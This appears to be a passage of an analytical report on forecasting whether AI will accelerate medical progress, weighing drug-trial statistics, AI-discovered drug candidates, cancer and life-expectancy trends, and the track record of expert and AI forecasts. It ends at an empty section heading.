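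Recruiting patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and the gaps between trials grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Faster drug discovery doesn't shorten recruitment or these gaps. An IQVIA executive argues in Applied Clinical Trials that AI could shorten the gaps by helping companies decide and prepare sooner, but there is no sign of this yet in the 2025 figures. Since the median moved by about a year in each direction between 2023 and 2025, a fall of one year in 2026 would be weak evidence that AI had shortened testing. For the earlier pipeline example to reach the low end of Amodei's prediction, testing would have to take no more than 5.9 years.

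Amodei's most measurable prediction is about cancer, which has the slowest trials and one of the lowest success rates. Wong and colleagues added up the median lengths of the three trial phases and got 13.1 years for cancer, compared with 5.9 to 7.2 years for other diseases. At that pace, a cancer drug that entered phase 1 in January 2026 would finish phase 3 in early 2039, after the latest of Amodei's windows ends. Many cancer drugs move faster, because companies overlap the phases and regulators approve some drugs on early results.

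Drug development is slow, so most drugs that will reach patients in the next five years are already in trials, which makes their number easier to forecast. The IQVIA Institute forecasts 70 to 80 new drugs a year worldwide over that period, after 79 in 2025. This is a good baseline because the institute published it in advance and based it on past success rates. A total of 150 in 2029 would be far above this baseline. There was also no surge at the start of the pipeline in 2025, when the number of phase 1 trials fell slightly in most areas of medicine.

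### The first counts of AI-discovered drugs

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues, a team led from the consultancy BCG, published the first analysis of how AI-discovered drugs had done in trials. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Among those with results, 21 of 24 had succeeded in phase 1 (about 87%) and four of ten in phase 2.

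The team defined AI-discovered drugs broadly, including molecules that AI had designed, vaccines, old drugs for which AI had found a new use, and drugs aimed at a target AI had picked out. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* objects that companies apply the label unevenly, and that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own announcements. Companies have more reason to announce successes than failures, which would make the success rates too high.

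Dropped drugs are also hard to classify. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* recounts that the developers of DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, abandoned it after phase 1 although it had looked safe. This could count as a success, because the trial went well, or as a failure, because the drug went no further. Wong and colleagues would count it as a failure, as they do any drug that has not moved on within 360 days of finishing phase 1, even if the company only ran out of money. If three of the 21 successes had ended like DSP-1181, this rule would cut the phase 1 success rate from 87% to 75%.

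The choice of benchmark matters just as much. Reports of the 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues usually compare its result with a historical phase 1 success rate of 40 to 65%. But the analysis counted each drug once, while most historical rates are based on every combination of drug and disease. When Wong and colleagues counted only the main disease each drug was being developed for, they found a phase 1 rate of 75.8%. With only 24 drugs, the plausible range for the AI rate is about 69% to 95%, so its advantage over that benchmark could be due to chance.

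IQVIA made a better comparison in 2026. Its analysts checked that each programme had involved AI, then compared programmes at small companies with others at companies of the same kind and size (Roland 2026, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed phase 1, a substantially higher share than in the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few programmes had finished phase 3 to compare. Success rates across the industry had not changed from the year before.

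IQVIA also defines "AI-enabled" differently from the 2024 analysis. In most of the programmes it counts as AI-enabled, AI designed a molecule for a target that biologists already knew. In a smaller share, AI found the target, and in some it only helped to choose which disease or which patients to treat. The group of programmes was small, though Roland doesn't give its size.

### Why phase 1 and phase 2 could differ

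Santoro's distinction between a wrong molecule and a wrong biological idea may explain this pattern. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, where AI has made the most progress, while phase 2 tests the biological idea.

Another explanation is that AI companies picked easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' argument that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and use chemistry less likely to cause safety problems. Such drugs would tend to pass phase 1 whether or not AI designed them, and should have some advantage in phase 2 because others have already shown that the target matters. If Bender and colleagues are right, it is slightly disappointing for AI-designed drugs only to match ordinary drugs in phase 2.

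Roland draws a more hopeful conclusion. If AI were only pushing bad drugs through phase 1, they would fail in phase 2 instead, and the phase 2 rate would drop. It did not, so more drugs should survive overall. Using Chancellor's rates for the later steps, the chance of approval for a drug entering phase 1 would be

0.75 × 0.28 × 0.505 = 10.6%

This is about 1.6 times the ordinary 6.7%. It would be a valuable improvement for the industry, but far from a tenfold speedup.

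BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a bolder prediction by PitchBook, a firm that sells data to investors, that the overall chance of success could rise from about 8% to 18%. Multiplying the 2024 results by Chancellor's rates for later stages gives almost the same number (0.875 × 0.4 × 0.505 = 17.7%). The 40% phase 2 rate in that calculation comes from four successes in ten trials. With the ordinary rate of 28%, the result would be 12.4%, so whether the success rate more than doubles or rises moderately depends largely on those ten trials.

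### How little ten results can show

A forecaster can work out what four successes in ten imply by starting with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After the ten results, the relative probability of each possible rate p is proportional to

p⁴ × (1 − p)⁶

The middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 17% to 69%, so the true phase 2 success rate for AI-discovered drugs could be well below the industry's 28% or more than twice that.

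Four successes in ten are only 1.25 times as likely if the true rate is 40% as if it is 30%. With this likelihood ratio, a forecaster who began at even odds between the two rates would raise the probability of the 40% rate from 50% to 56%.

To plan a larger test, suppose that ordinary drugs pass phase 2 exactly 30% of the time. The forecaster accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 40%. The number of results needed is

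n = (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6))² ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 172

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the forecaster had to estimate the ordinary rate from a matched group of drugs too, each group would need about 356 results. The required number falls quickly as the improvement grows:

| True phase 2 success rate with AI | Results needed to tell it from 30% |
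|---|---|
| 35% | 676 |
| 40% | 172 |
| 50% | 44 |
| 60% | 20 |

If 20 AI-discovered drugs finished phase 2 each year, a forecaster would need almost nine years to confirm a success rate of 40% but only about a year to confirm 60%. A small improvement will therefore remain in dispute for most of the forecast window, while a large one should show up early. Amodei's prediction depends on a large improvement if trials stay slow. The success rate is only useful as a test if someone chooses the list of drugs before the results arrive, because a year's 20 best-publicised results would be a biased sample.

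### Zasocitinib

By November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug discovered by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin. The pill blocks TYK2, a protein that helps drive inflammation. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it for about $4 billion.

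In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71% of patients who took zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% of those who took a placebo. In June, Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that it had also beaten Sotyktu, a rival pill that blocks the same protein. In the full results, released in September, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients, compared with 13.9% for Sotyktu, according to Campbell (2026) in *EADV 2026*. The FDA plans to decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

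People disagree about whether zasocitinib is an AI-discovered drug. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulation, which calculates how tightly a molecule should bind to a protein. Biologists already knew the protein the drug targets. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. Zasocitinib doesn't count as AI-discovered if AI must have found the target, but it does if machine learning only needs to have helped choose the molecule, a standard many other recent drugs would also meet.

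A forecaster should decide before March whether to include the drug, because it will be tempting to include it only if it succeeds. Either way, approval should hardly change the forecast. Chancellor found that regulators approve 91.8% of applications, so even if the acceleration thesis made approval certain, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.918 = 1.09.

Zasocitinib will have gone from an identified compound to a decision in about seven years, compared with a median of ten for clinical development alone. This fits Amodei's argument that very effective drugs get through trials faster. But Takeda was working on a target that a rival's drug had already proved useful, which speeds up ordinary drugs too.

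### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a better test of what AI can do, because generative AI both identified the target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed the drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. It blocks a protein called TNIK, which nobody had previously linked to fibrosis, according to one of the trial's lead investigators.

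*Redefining drug discovery* describes the drug's phase 2a trial, an early test of benefit in which 71 patients at 21 centres in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. At the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The gain is encouraging because the disease usually only gets worse. But each group was small, since the 71 patients were split between a placebo and more than one dose, and 12 weeks is a short time in an illness that lasts for years.

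The first patient in the phase 3 trial received the drug in September 2026. About 320 people at 47 Chinese centres will take it or a placebo for a year, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. By Chancellor's rates, a drug that enters phase 3 has about an even chance of approval (0.55 × 0.918 = 50%). A clear success would be important because it would show that AI can find a new, treatable cause of disease, but it would be a single case, and researchers already validate roughly ten new drug targets a year.

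Some other late-stage results should arrive sooner. Generate Biomedicines has started two phase 3 trials of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, each planned for 786 people. Results are expected between late 2028 and early 2029, according to the trial registry. The company describes the antibody as "optimized using AI", so success would show that AI can improve a molecule, but not that it can find a target.

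### Drugs that failed

Verge Genomics used AI to identify a possible treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the drug, VRG50635, did not get past an early trial. Better biological ideas would matter most for diseases like ALS, because existing treatments do little.

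Recursion Pharmaceuticals tested REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, in a phase 2 trial. The trial gave a positive signal, but the company dropped the drug in May 2025, IntuitionLabs reports. *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the decision to limited efficacy. This outcome is a reason for caution about rentosertib, whose evidence of benefit also comes from a small phase 2 trial.

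Neither these failures nor zasocitinib's success is decisive. If the 75 drugs in the 2024 analysis have the ordinary 6.7% chance of approval, about five will reach patients. If PitchBook's 18% is right, 13 or 14 will. Most of the drugs fail under either forecast, so any single failure is nearly as likely under one as under the other. The lack of any approval by November 2026 is also weak evidence, because with a median development time of ten years, most drugs that entered trials after 2015 would still be in development or would already have failed.

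The final number of approvals from this group would be more informative. Exactly ten approvals among the 75 drugs would be about 4.4 times as likely if each drug has an 18% chance as if each has a 6.7% chance. But the last of these drugs may not finish until the mid-2030s, and the result will reflect the AI of the early 2020s.

### Cancer death rates

Amodei's prediction ultimately concerns what happens to patients, and death rates measure this more directly than approvals. To fall by 95% in ten years, the cancer death rate would have to drop by 26% a year:

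1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

The age-adjusted cancer death rate in the United States fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022. That is an average of 1.3% a year, somewhat slower than the 2% that Amodei uses. Relative to this slower pace, his target requires a speedup of about 23 times instead of 15.

| Yearly fall in the death rate | Total fall after ten years | Speedup compared with 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
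| 1.3% | 12% | 0.6 |
| 2% | 18% | 1 |
| 5% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 65% | 5.2 |
| 26% | 95% | 15 |

A fall of 10% a year would miss Amodei's cancer target by a wide margin, but it would still be a fivefold speedup, which is the low end of his general prediction. Forecasters should therefore score the target and the speedup separately.

Death rates for a single disease have fallen by more than 26% in a year. In 1996, American doctors began to treat HIV with combinations that included a new class of drugs, and the HIV death rate fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. Deaths can therefore fall almost at once when a very effective treatment exists. But HIV is one virus, and similar combinations work in most patients, whereas cancer is hundreds of diseases with different mutations, and tumours often become resistant to drugs that worked at first.

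A sudden drop in deaths can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a new drug gives every patient with a certain cancer three more years of life but cures nobody. Deaths from that cancer would almost stop for three years and then return to nearly their old level. A forecaster would have to watch the death rate for longer than the time the drug adds to tell a delay from a cure.

A fall in cancer death rates would not necessarily be due to AI, or even to better drugs. Much of the decline since 1991 came from people giving up smoking, and doctors also find some cancers earlier. A forecaster can partly allow for these other causes by comparing cancers that have new treatments with cancers that don't.

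### Life expectancy

The lifespan prediction looks less extreme when compared with the 20th century's gains. Amodei notes that life expectancy almost doubled in that century, from about 40 years to about 75, and reasons that another century of progress could double it again to 150. However, much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, and that part can't be repeated.

The record since the Second World War is a better baseline. American life expectancy rose by about 12 or 13 years between 1946 and 2023, from around 66 to around 78 or 79 depending on the data series. That is roughly one year every six years. At this pace, a century of progress would add about 16 years and bring life expectancy to around 95. Reaching 150 would take more than 400 years, so reaching it in ten years would require progress over 40 times as fast. That is far more than the tenfold speedup from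 which Amodei derives his lifespan prediction.

The way statisticians calculate life expectancy makes large gains harder still. They take this year's death rate at each age and work out how long a newborn would live, on average, if those rates never changed. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. If medicine halved the risk at every age, a 68-year-old would face the risk a 60-year-old faces now, and life expectancy would rise by about eight years. Adding 72 years would take nine such halvings, cutting the death rate at every age by a factor of about 500. Curing one disease, even cancer, would add only a few years, because the people saved would soon face the risk of dying from something else.

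Because the figure responds to current death rates, forecasters using this method would not have to wait 150 years to see whether people were on course to live that long. But the figure also responds to events unrelated to science. American life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021, largely because of COVID, and recovered to 78.4 by 2023. Someone who measured from 2021 to 2023 would find a gain of one year per calendar year, six times the post-war pace, and could mistake the end of the pandemic for faster medical progress.

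### Why health statistics move last

New drugs have to pass trials before they can affect deaths. Doctors then have to learn about them, health systems have to pay for them, and statistical offices typically need a year or more to publish final figures. Amodei's predicted 95% cut in new cancer cases would take even longer to confirm than the cut in deaths, because many tumours grow for years before anyone finds them. A treatment that stopped new tumours from forming would still leave a large number of existing ones to be found.

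The delays also leave less time for the fall itself. Suppose the clock starts in 2026 and the first much better cancer drugs reach patients in 2033, after seven years of trials and review. If the death rate had kept falling by 2% a year until then, it would stand at 87% of its starting level. To reach 5% by 2036, it would have to fall by

1 − (0.05 ÷ 0.87)^(1/3) = 61% a year

That is faster than HIV deaths fell in the year of their steepest decline, and it would have to last for three years across every common cancer. If no drug with a very large effect on a common cancer has reached phase 3 by about 2031, a forecaster can treat the 2036 cancer target as almost impossible to meet.

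## How well forecasters have predicted AI and science

Health statistics can't confirm or refute the acceleration thesis until the 2030s, so many people will rely on expert forecasts until then. Experts and professional forecasters have made hundreds of dated predictions about AI since 2022, and most of those that have come due underestimated what AI would be able to do. Very few of the forecasts about medicine have come due.

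### Two Millennium Prize problems

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed 339 experts since June 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). They include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

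In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030. The median expert gave 60% for 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). By November 2026, AI had produced or helped produce proofs for two of the problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

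The 20% forecast shows how surprising this was. If the chance was the same in every year from August 2025 to the end of 2030, a period of 5.4 years, it was

1 − 0.8^(1/5.4) = 4% a year

The first proof came after 13 months, an outcome to which the forecast gave a probability of only about 4%.

However, the question is still officially open, because under its terms a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. Clay's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Clay has announced only one prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, and did so seven years after the proof was published. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, defended this unhurried process. If a journal publishes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2027, Clay could recognise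 it in 2029 at the earliest, or in 2034 if it takes seven years again.

Some forecasters probably allowed for these rules. A forecaster who gave official recognition by 2030 a 20% chance, and thought Clay had an even chance of confirming a solution in time, would give the proof itself a 40% chance. That still implies only a 10% chance of a proof within 13 months, so the rules explain only part of the error.

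Forecasts also varied widely around the medians. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81% for 2040, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, gave 40% for 2030, twice the median. He was influenced by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. OpenAI was the first to solve one, within a few months of the date Hassabis had suggested.

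AI researchers' forecasts had been much further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

### The wording of the scenario question

One of the panel's first questions was more directly about whether AI will accelerate science. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

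But the question had not asked for a probability. It had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. If it doesn't, 17% will choose it anyway, because people judge progress differently. The expert's best answer is then

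0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17% = 23%

Someone who answers 23% could therefore think the chance is less than half that. After readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The institute worded the question indirectly because people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. But some respondents misread the question and gave a probability instead, so the answers mix two quantities. Even the slow scenario had robots making coffee in some homes, so respondents who expected less progress had no option to choose. The 23% is therefore not a usable prior for the acceleration thesis.

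### AI-discovered drugs in 2040

The panel also forecast what share of the sales of newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The median expert said 25%. The most optimistic quarter of experts said 50% or more, and the most pessimistic quarter said 10% or less. The median superforecaster said 45%. This was the only topic in the first three surveys on which superforecasters expected more from AI than the experts did.

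These shares are compatible with no acceleration at all, because AI-discovered drugs could simply replace drugs that companies would have found anyway. They do suggest an upper limit. If every AI-discovered drug is an addition, and sales of other new drugs stay the same, total sales of new drugs grow by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − AI's share)

The median expert's 25% gives a speedup of at most 1.3 times, and the superforecasters' 45% gives 1.8 times. A share of 50% gives a twofold speedup, and a tenfold speedup would require 90%. By this measure, the superforecasters expected medicine to speed up by less than a factor of two by 2040.

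Nobody can score these forecasts yet, since no AI-discovered drug had won approval by November 2026. The score will depend on which drugs count as AI-discovered, and people already disagree about whether zasocitinib does.

### Health under slow and rapid AI progress

In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast health, given either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts, from *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

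| Measure | In 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| American life expectancy, in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Rapid AI progress makes a large difference in these forecasts, but a far smaller one than Amodei predicts. Deaths from the three diseases would fall by 5.8% a year in the rapid case and 1.5% in the slow case. Even in the rapid case, half a million people would die of them in 2050. Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

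The gap is wider for life expectancy. In the rapid case, it rises by 16 years in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. It rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. That is a speedup factor of only

16 ÷ 13 = 1.2

A century of progress at the post-war pace would add about 17 years to life expectancy. If AI compressed that progress into a decade, life expectancy would reach 95 in the late 2030s, about 60 years earlier than the median expert expects even with rapid AI progress. Amodei's figure for life expectancy is higher still, at 150.

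The forecasters were cautious mostly because of obstacles that remain after a discovery. Many doubted that new treatments would be the main factor in reducing deaths from the three diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. This argument is strong for tuberculosis and malaria, since doctors can already cure most cases, but weaker for cancer in rich countries, where patients often die because no effective treatment exists.

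Conditional forecasts like these are hard to check. If AI progress turns out to be rapid, nobody will learn whether the forecasts for slow progress were right, and the size of AI's effect will remain an estimate. The dates are also too distant for anyone to use the outcomes to judge the acceleration thesis within its window.

### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022, the institute held a tournament on existential risks, in which superforecasters and specialists also made short-term forecasts. The institute scored these in 2025, including forecasts of how AI would perform on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. Superforecasters had put the chance of a gold-medal performance by AI at the olympiad by 2025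 at 2.3%.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all topics. Both were too optimistic about some climate technologies. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheaper faster than it did. So forecasters who were too cautious about AI software could still be too hopeful about a technology that required building physical plants.

Todd found a similar pattern for AI when he compared forecasts with progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months.

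Todd scored his own forecasts too. In August 2025, he forecast AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. He expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel. The outcome fell within the range he gave for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too low.

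He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Low scores tend to multiply at a steady rate, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the next step to add another two percentage points will forecast too little progress.

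Experts were still too cautious in 2026. The evaluator METR measures the longest software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, in which the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours.

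Forecasts of public events are not usually so consistently biased. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low, so a good overall record does not guarantee good forecasts about AI.

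Bold public predictions have missed in the opposite direction. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled predictions. The misses include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and, from Amodei, that AI would soon write 90% of code. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, so its 20% success rate is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right.

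### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

The scenario's predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It predicted that AI's score on a test of fixing software faults would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. AI also sped up AI research less than the scenario assumed, mainly because the two writers had overestimated how much it was helping at the start.

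The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by subject first, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging all 15 directly would give 75%. With more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90% in August.

Even at 65%, the dates slip by less than one might expect. In the scenario, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the pace gives

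21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months

This moves the period from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it to start somewhat later because computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly.

The forecasters were grading their own work, but they could do so only because they had published numbers with dates. Nobody can calculate a pace for Amodei's essay, because it gives end points but no values for the years between.

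### Forecasts ten years ahead or more

The scored forecasts of AI cover at most three years, while the acceleration thesis covers five to ten. Evidence about longer forecasts comes from other subjects. In a 2013 study of old technology forecasts, Shannon Fye and three colleagues found that accuracy fell as the horizon grew and that quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. If that holds for medicine, there is no general reason to shift a ten-year forecast earlier or later.

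Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped found the institute, asked people in 1988 and 1997 which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even in the shorter forecasts. Accuracy fell the further ahead people forecast, and it fell faster on borders.

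Tetlock and colleagues warn that their samples were small and their measure of expertise was crude. They also chose things that rarely change, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Death rates and life expectancy usually change slowly too, but the acceleration thesis is that AI will break those slow trends. Success at forecasting stable trends is little evidence that people can foresee a break, so it gives little support to the panel's modest forecasts for health.

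The study also describes a common mistake that a forecaster can easily check for. People tend to underestimate how quickly a small yearly chance adds up. If a breakthrough has a 5% chance each year, its chance within ten years is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance in one year and 10% over the decade is being inconsistent, unless they expect the yearly chance to fall. The panel's medians for the Millennium Prize problems don't have this inconsistency. A constant 4% chance a year would give 47% by 2040, but the median expert gave 60%, which implies a rising yearly chance.

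### AI models as forecasters of science

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. In early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030 (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026). By July 2026, AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that test (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In a separate contest that summer, ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems, but the margin was so small that it could easily have been chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

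Forecasting scientific results seems to be harder. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues asked six models whether an advance would happen, by what method, and when. They based the test on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and scored the models on advances that came after the models' training data ended.

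OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a result would appear by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. All six models predicted that advances would come later than they did, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. For example, it predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs that researchers published in December 2025.

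This lateness may arise partly because the timing questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a kind of advance is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next six years, so a sensible forecast is three years. If a test includes only the advances that arrived in the first two years, their average wait was one year, and the forecast looks two years too late. Wu and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence that science is moving faster than AI models predict.

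The questions were also extremely specific. A model could fail to predict one finding about opioid receptors and still correctly forecast how many new painkillers will enter trials next year. The claim that AI will accelerate science depends on such totals, which the test did not cover.

No one yet knows how well AI handles conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to cancer deaths if powerful AI arrived in 2028. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists this among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. For now, a forecaster can use AI for an inexpensive second forecast of short-term indicators, but should not treat AI's forecast of the whole thesis, that AI will accelerate science, as expert evidence.

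### Whether to correct for past errors

The errors in this record differ by subject, so a forecaster would be wrong to assume that everything will happen sooner than experts say.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's test scores | FrontierMath at 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Much too slow |
| AI revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic at $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
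| Use at work | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too slow |
| Effect on employment | No large effect by late 2026 | No large effect | About right |
| Replacing a profession | Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | They were not | Much too fast |
| Medicine | Genome research transforms treatment by 2015 or 2020 | It did not | Much too fast |

Part of the difference comes from who made the forecasts, since the first three rows show typical or careful forecasters and the last two show enthusiasts. But the pattern also fits the bottleneck argument: forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, while enthusiasts have expected changes that depend on hospitals, trials and employers too soon. No forecast of AI's effect on death rates has reached its target date, so nobody knows whether the panel is too optimistic or too pessimistic about health.

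Some correction to forecasts of AI's abilities is reasonable, but a long list of misses can overstate the case for it. Suppose a forecaster thinks a panel is equally likely to be biased towards slow progress or unbiased. A biased panel would predict progress that is too slow on 80% of questions, and an unbiased one on 50%. Five independent misses on the slow side would give a likelihood ratio of (0.8 ÷ 0.5)^5 = 10.5 and raise the probability of bias to 91%. But if all five have the same cause, such as the faster trend that began in 2024, they are little more evidence than one miss. Counted as one miss, they give a ratio of 1.6 and raise the probability only to 62%.

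Newer forecasts may also already include the correction. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. The panel's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Someone who measures the bias in 2025 forecasts and applies the full correction to 2026 forecasts would correct for part of it twice.

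A correction for errors in forecasting AI's abilities should change the date the AI is expected to arrive, but not how long the medical steps take or how much AI speeds up science after it arrives. In spring 2026, the median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, was 2050. A forecaster who halves that 24-year wait would expect it in 2038. If the treatments it discovers take ten more years to reach patients, they arrive in 2048 instead of 2060, so the wait for treatments falls by only about a third, from 34 years to 22.

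Adjusting company leaders' predictions for delay requires the same caution. If their predictions take one to three times as long as they expect, which is Todd's range, the century of medical progress that Amodei predicts in ten years would take 10 to 30 years, or about 3 to 10 times the normal pace. But Todd's range comes from short-term predictions about AI, and medical predictions could be late by much more.

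Short-term forecasts would show how well people can predict progress in medicine. People could record now how many drugs they expect to enter phase 1 in 2028, or what share they expect to pass phase 2, and score the answers well before longer-term predictions can be judged. The IQVIA Institute has already forecast 70 to 80 new drugs a year, and the first year of that forecast can be scored in 2027.

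## How to update when the signals disagree

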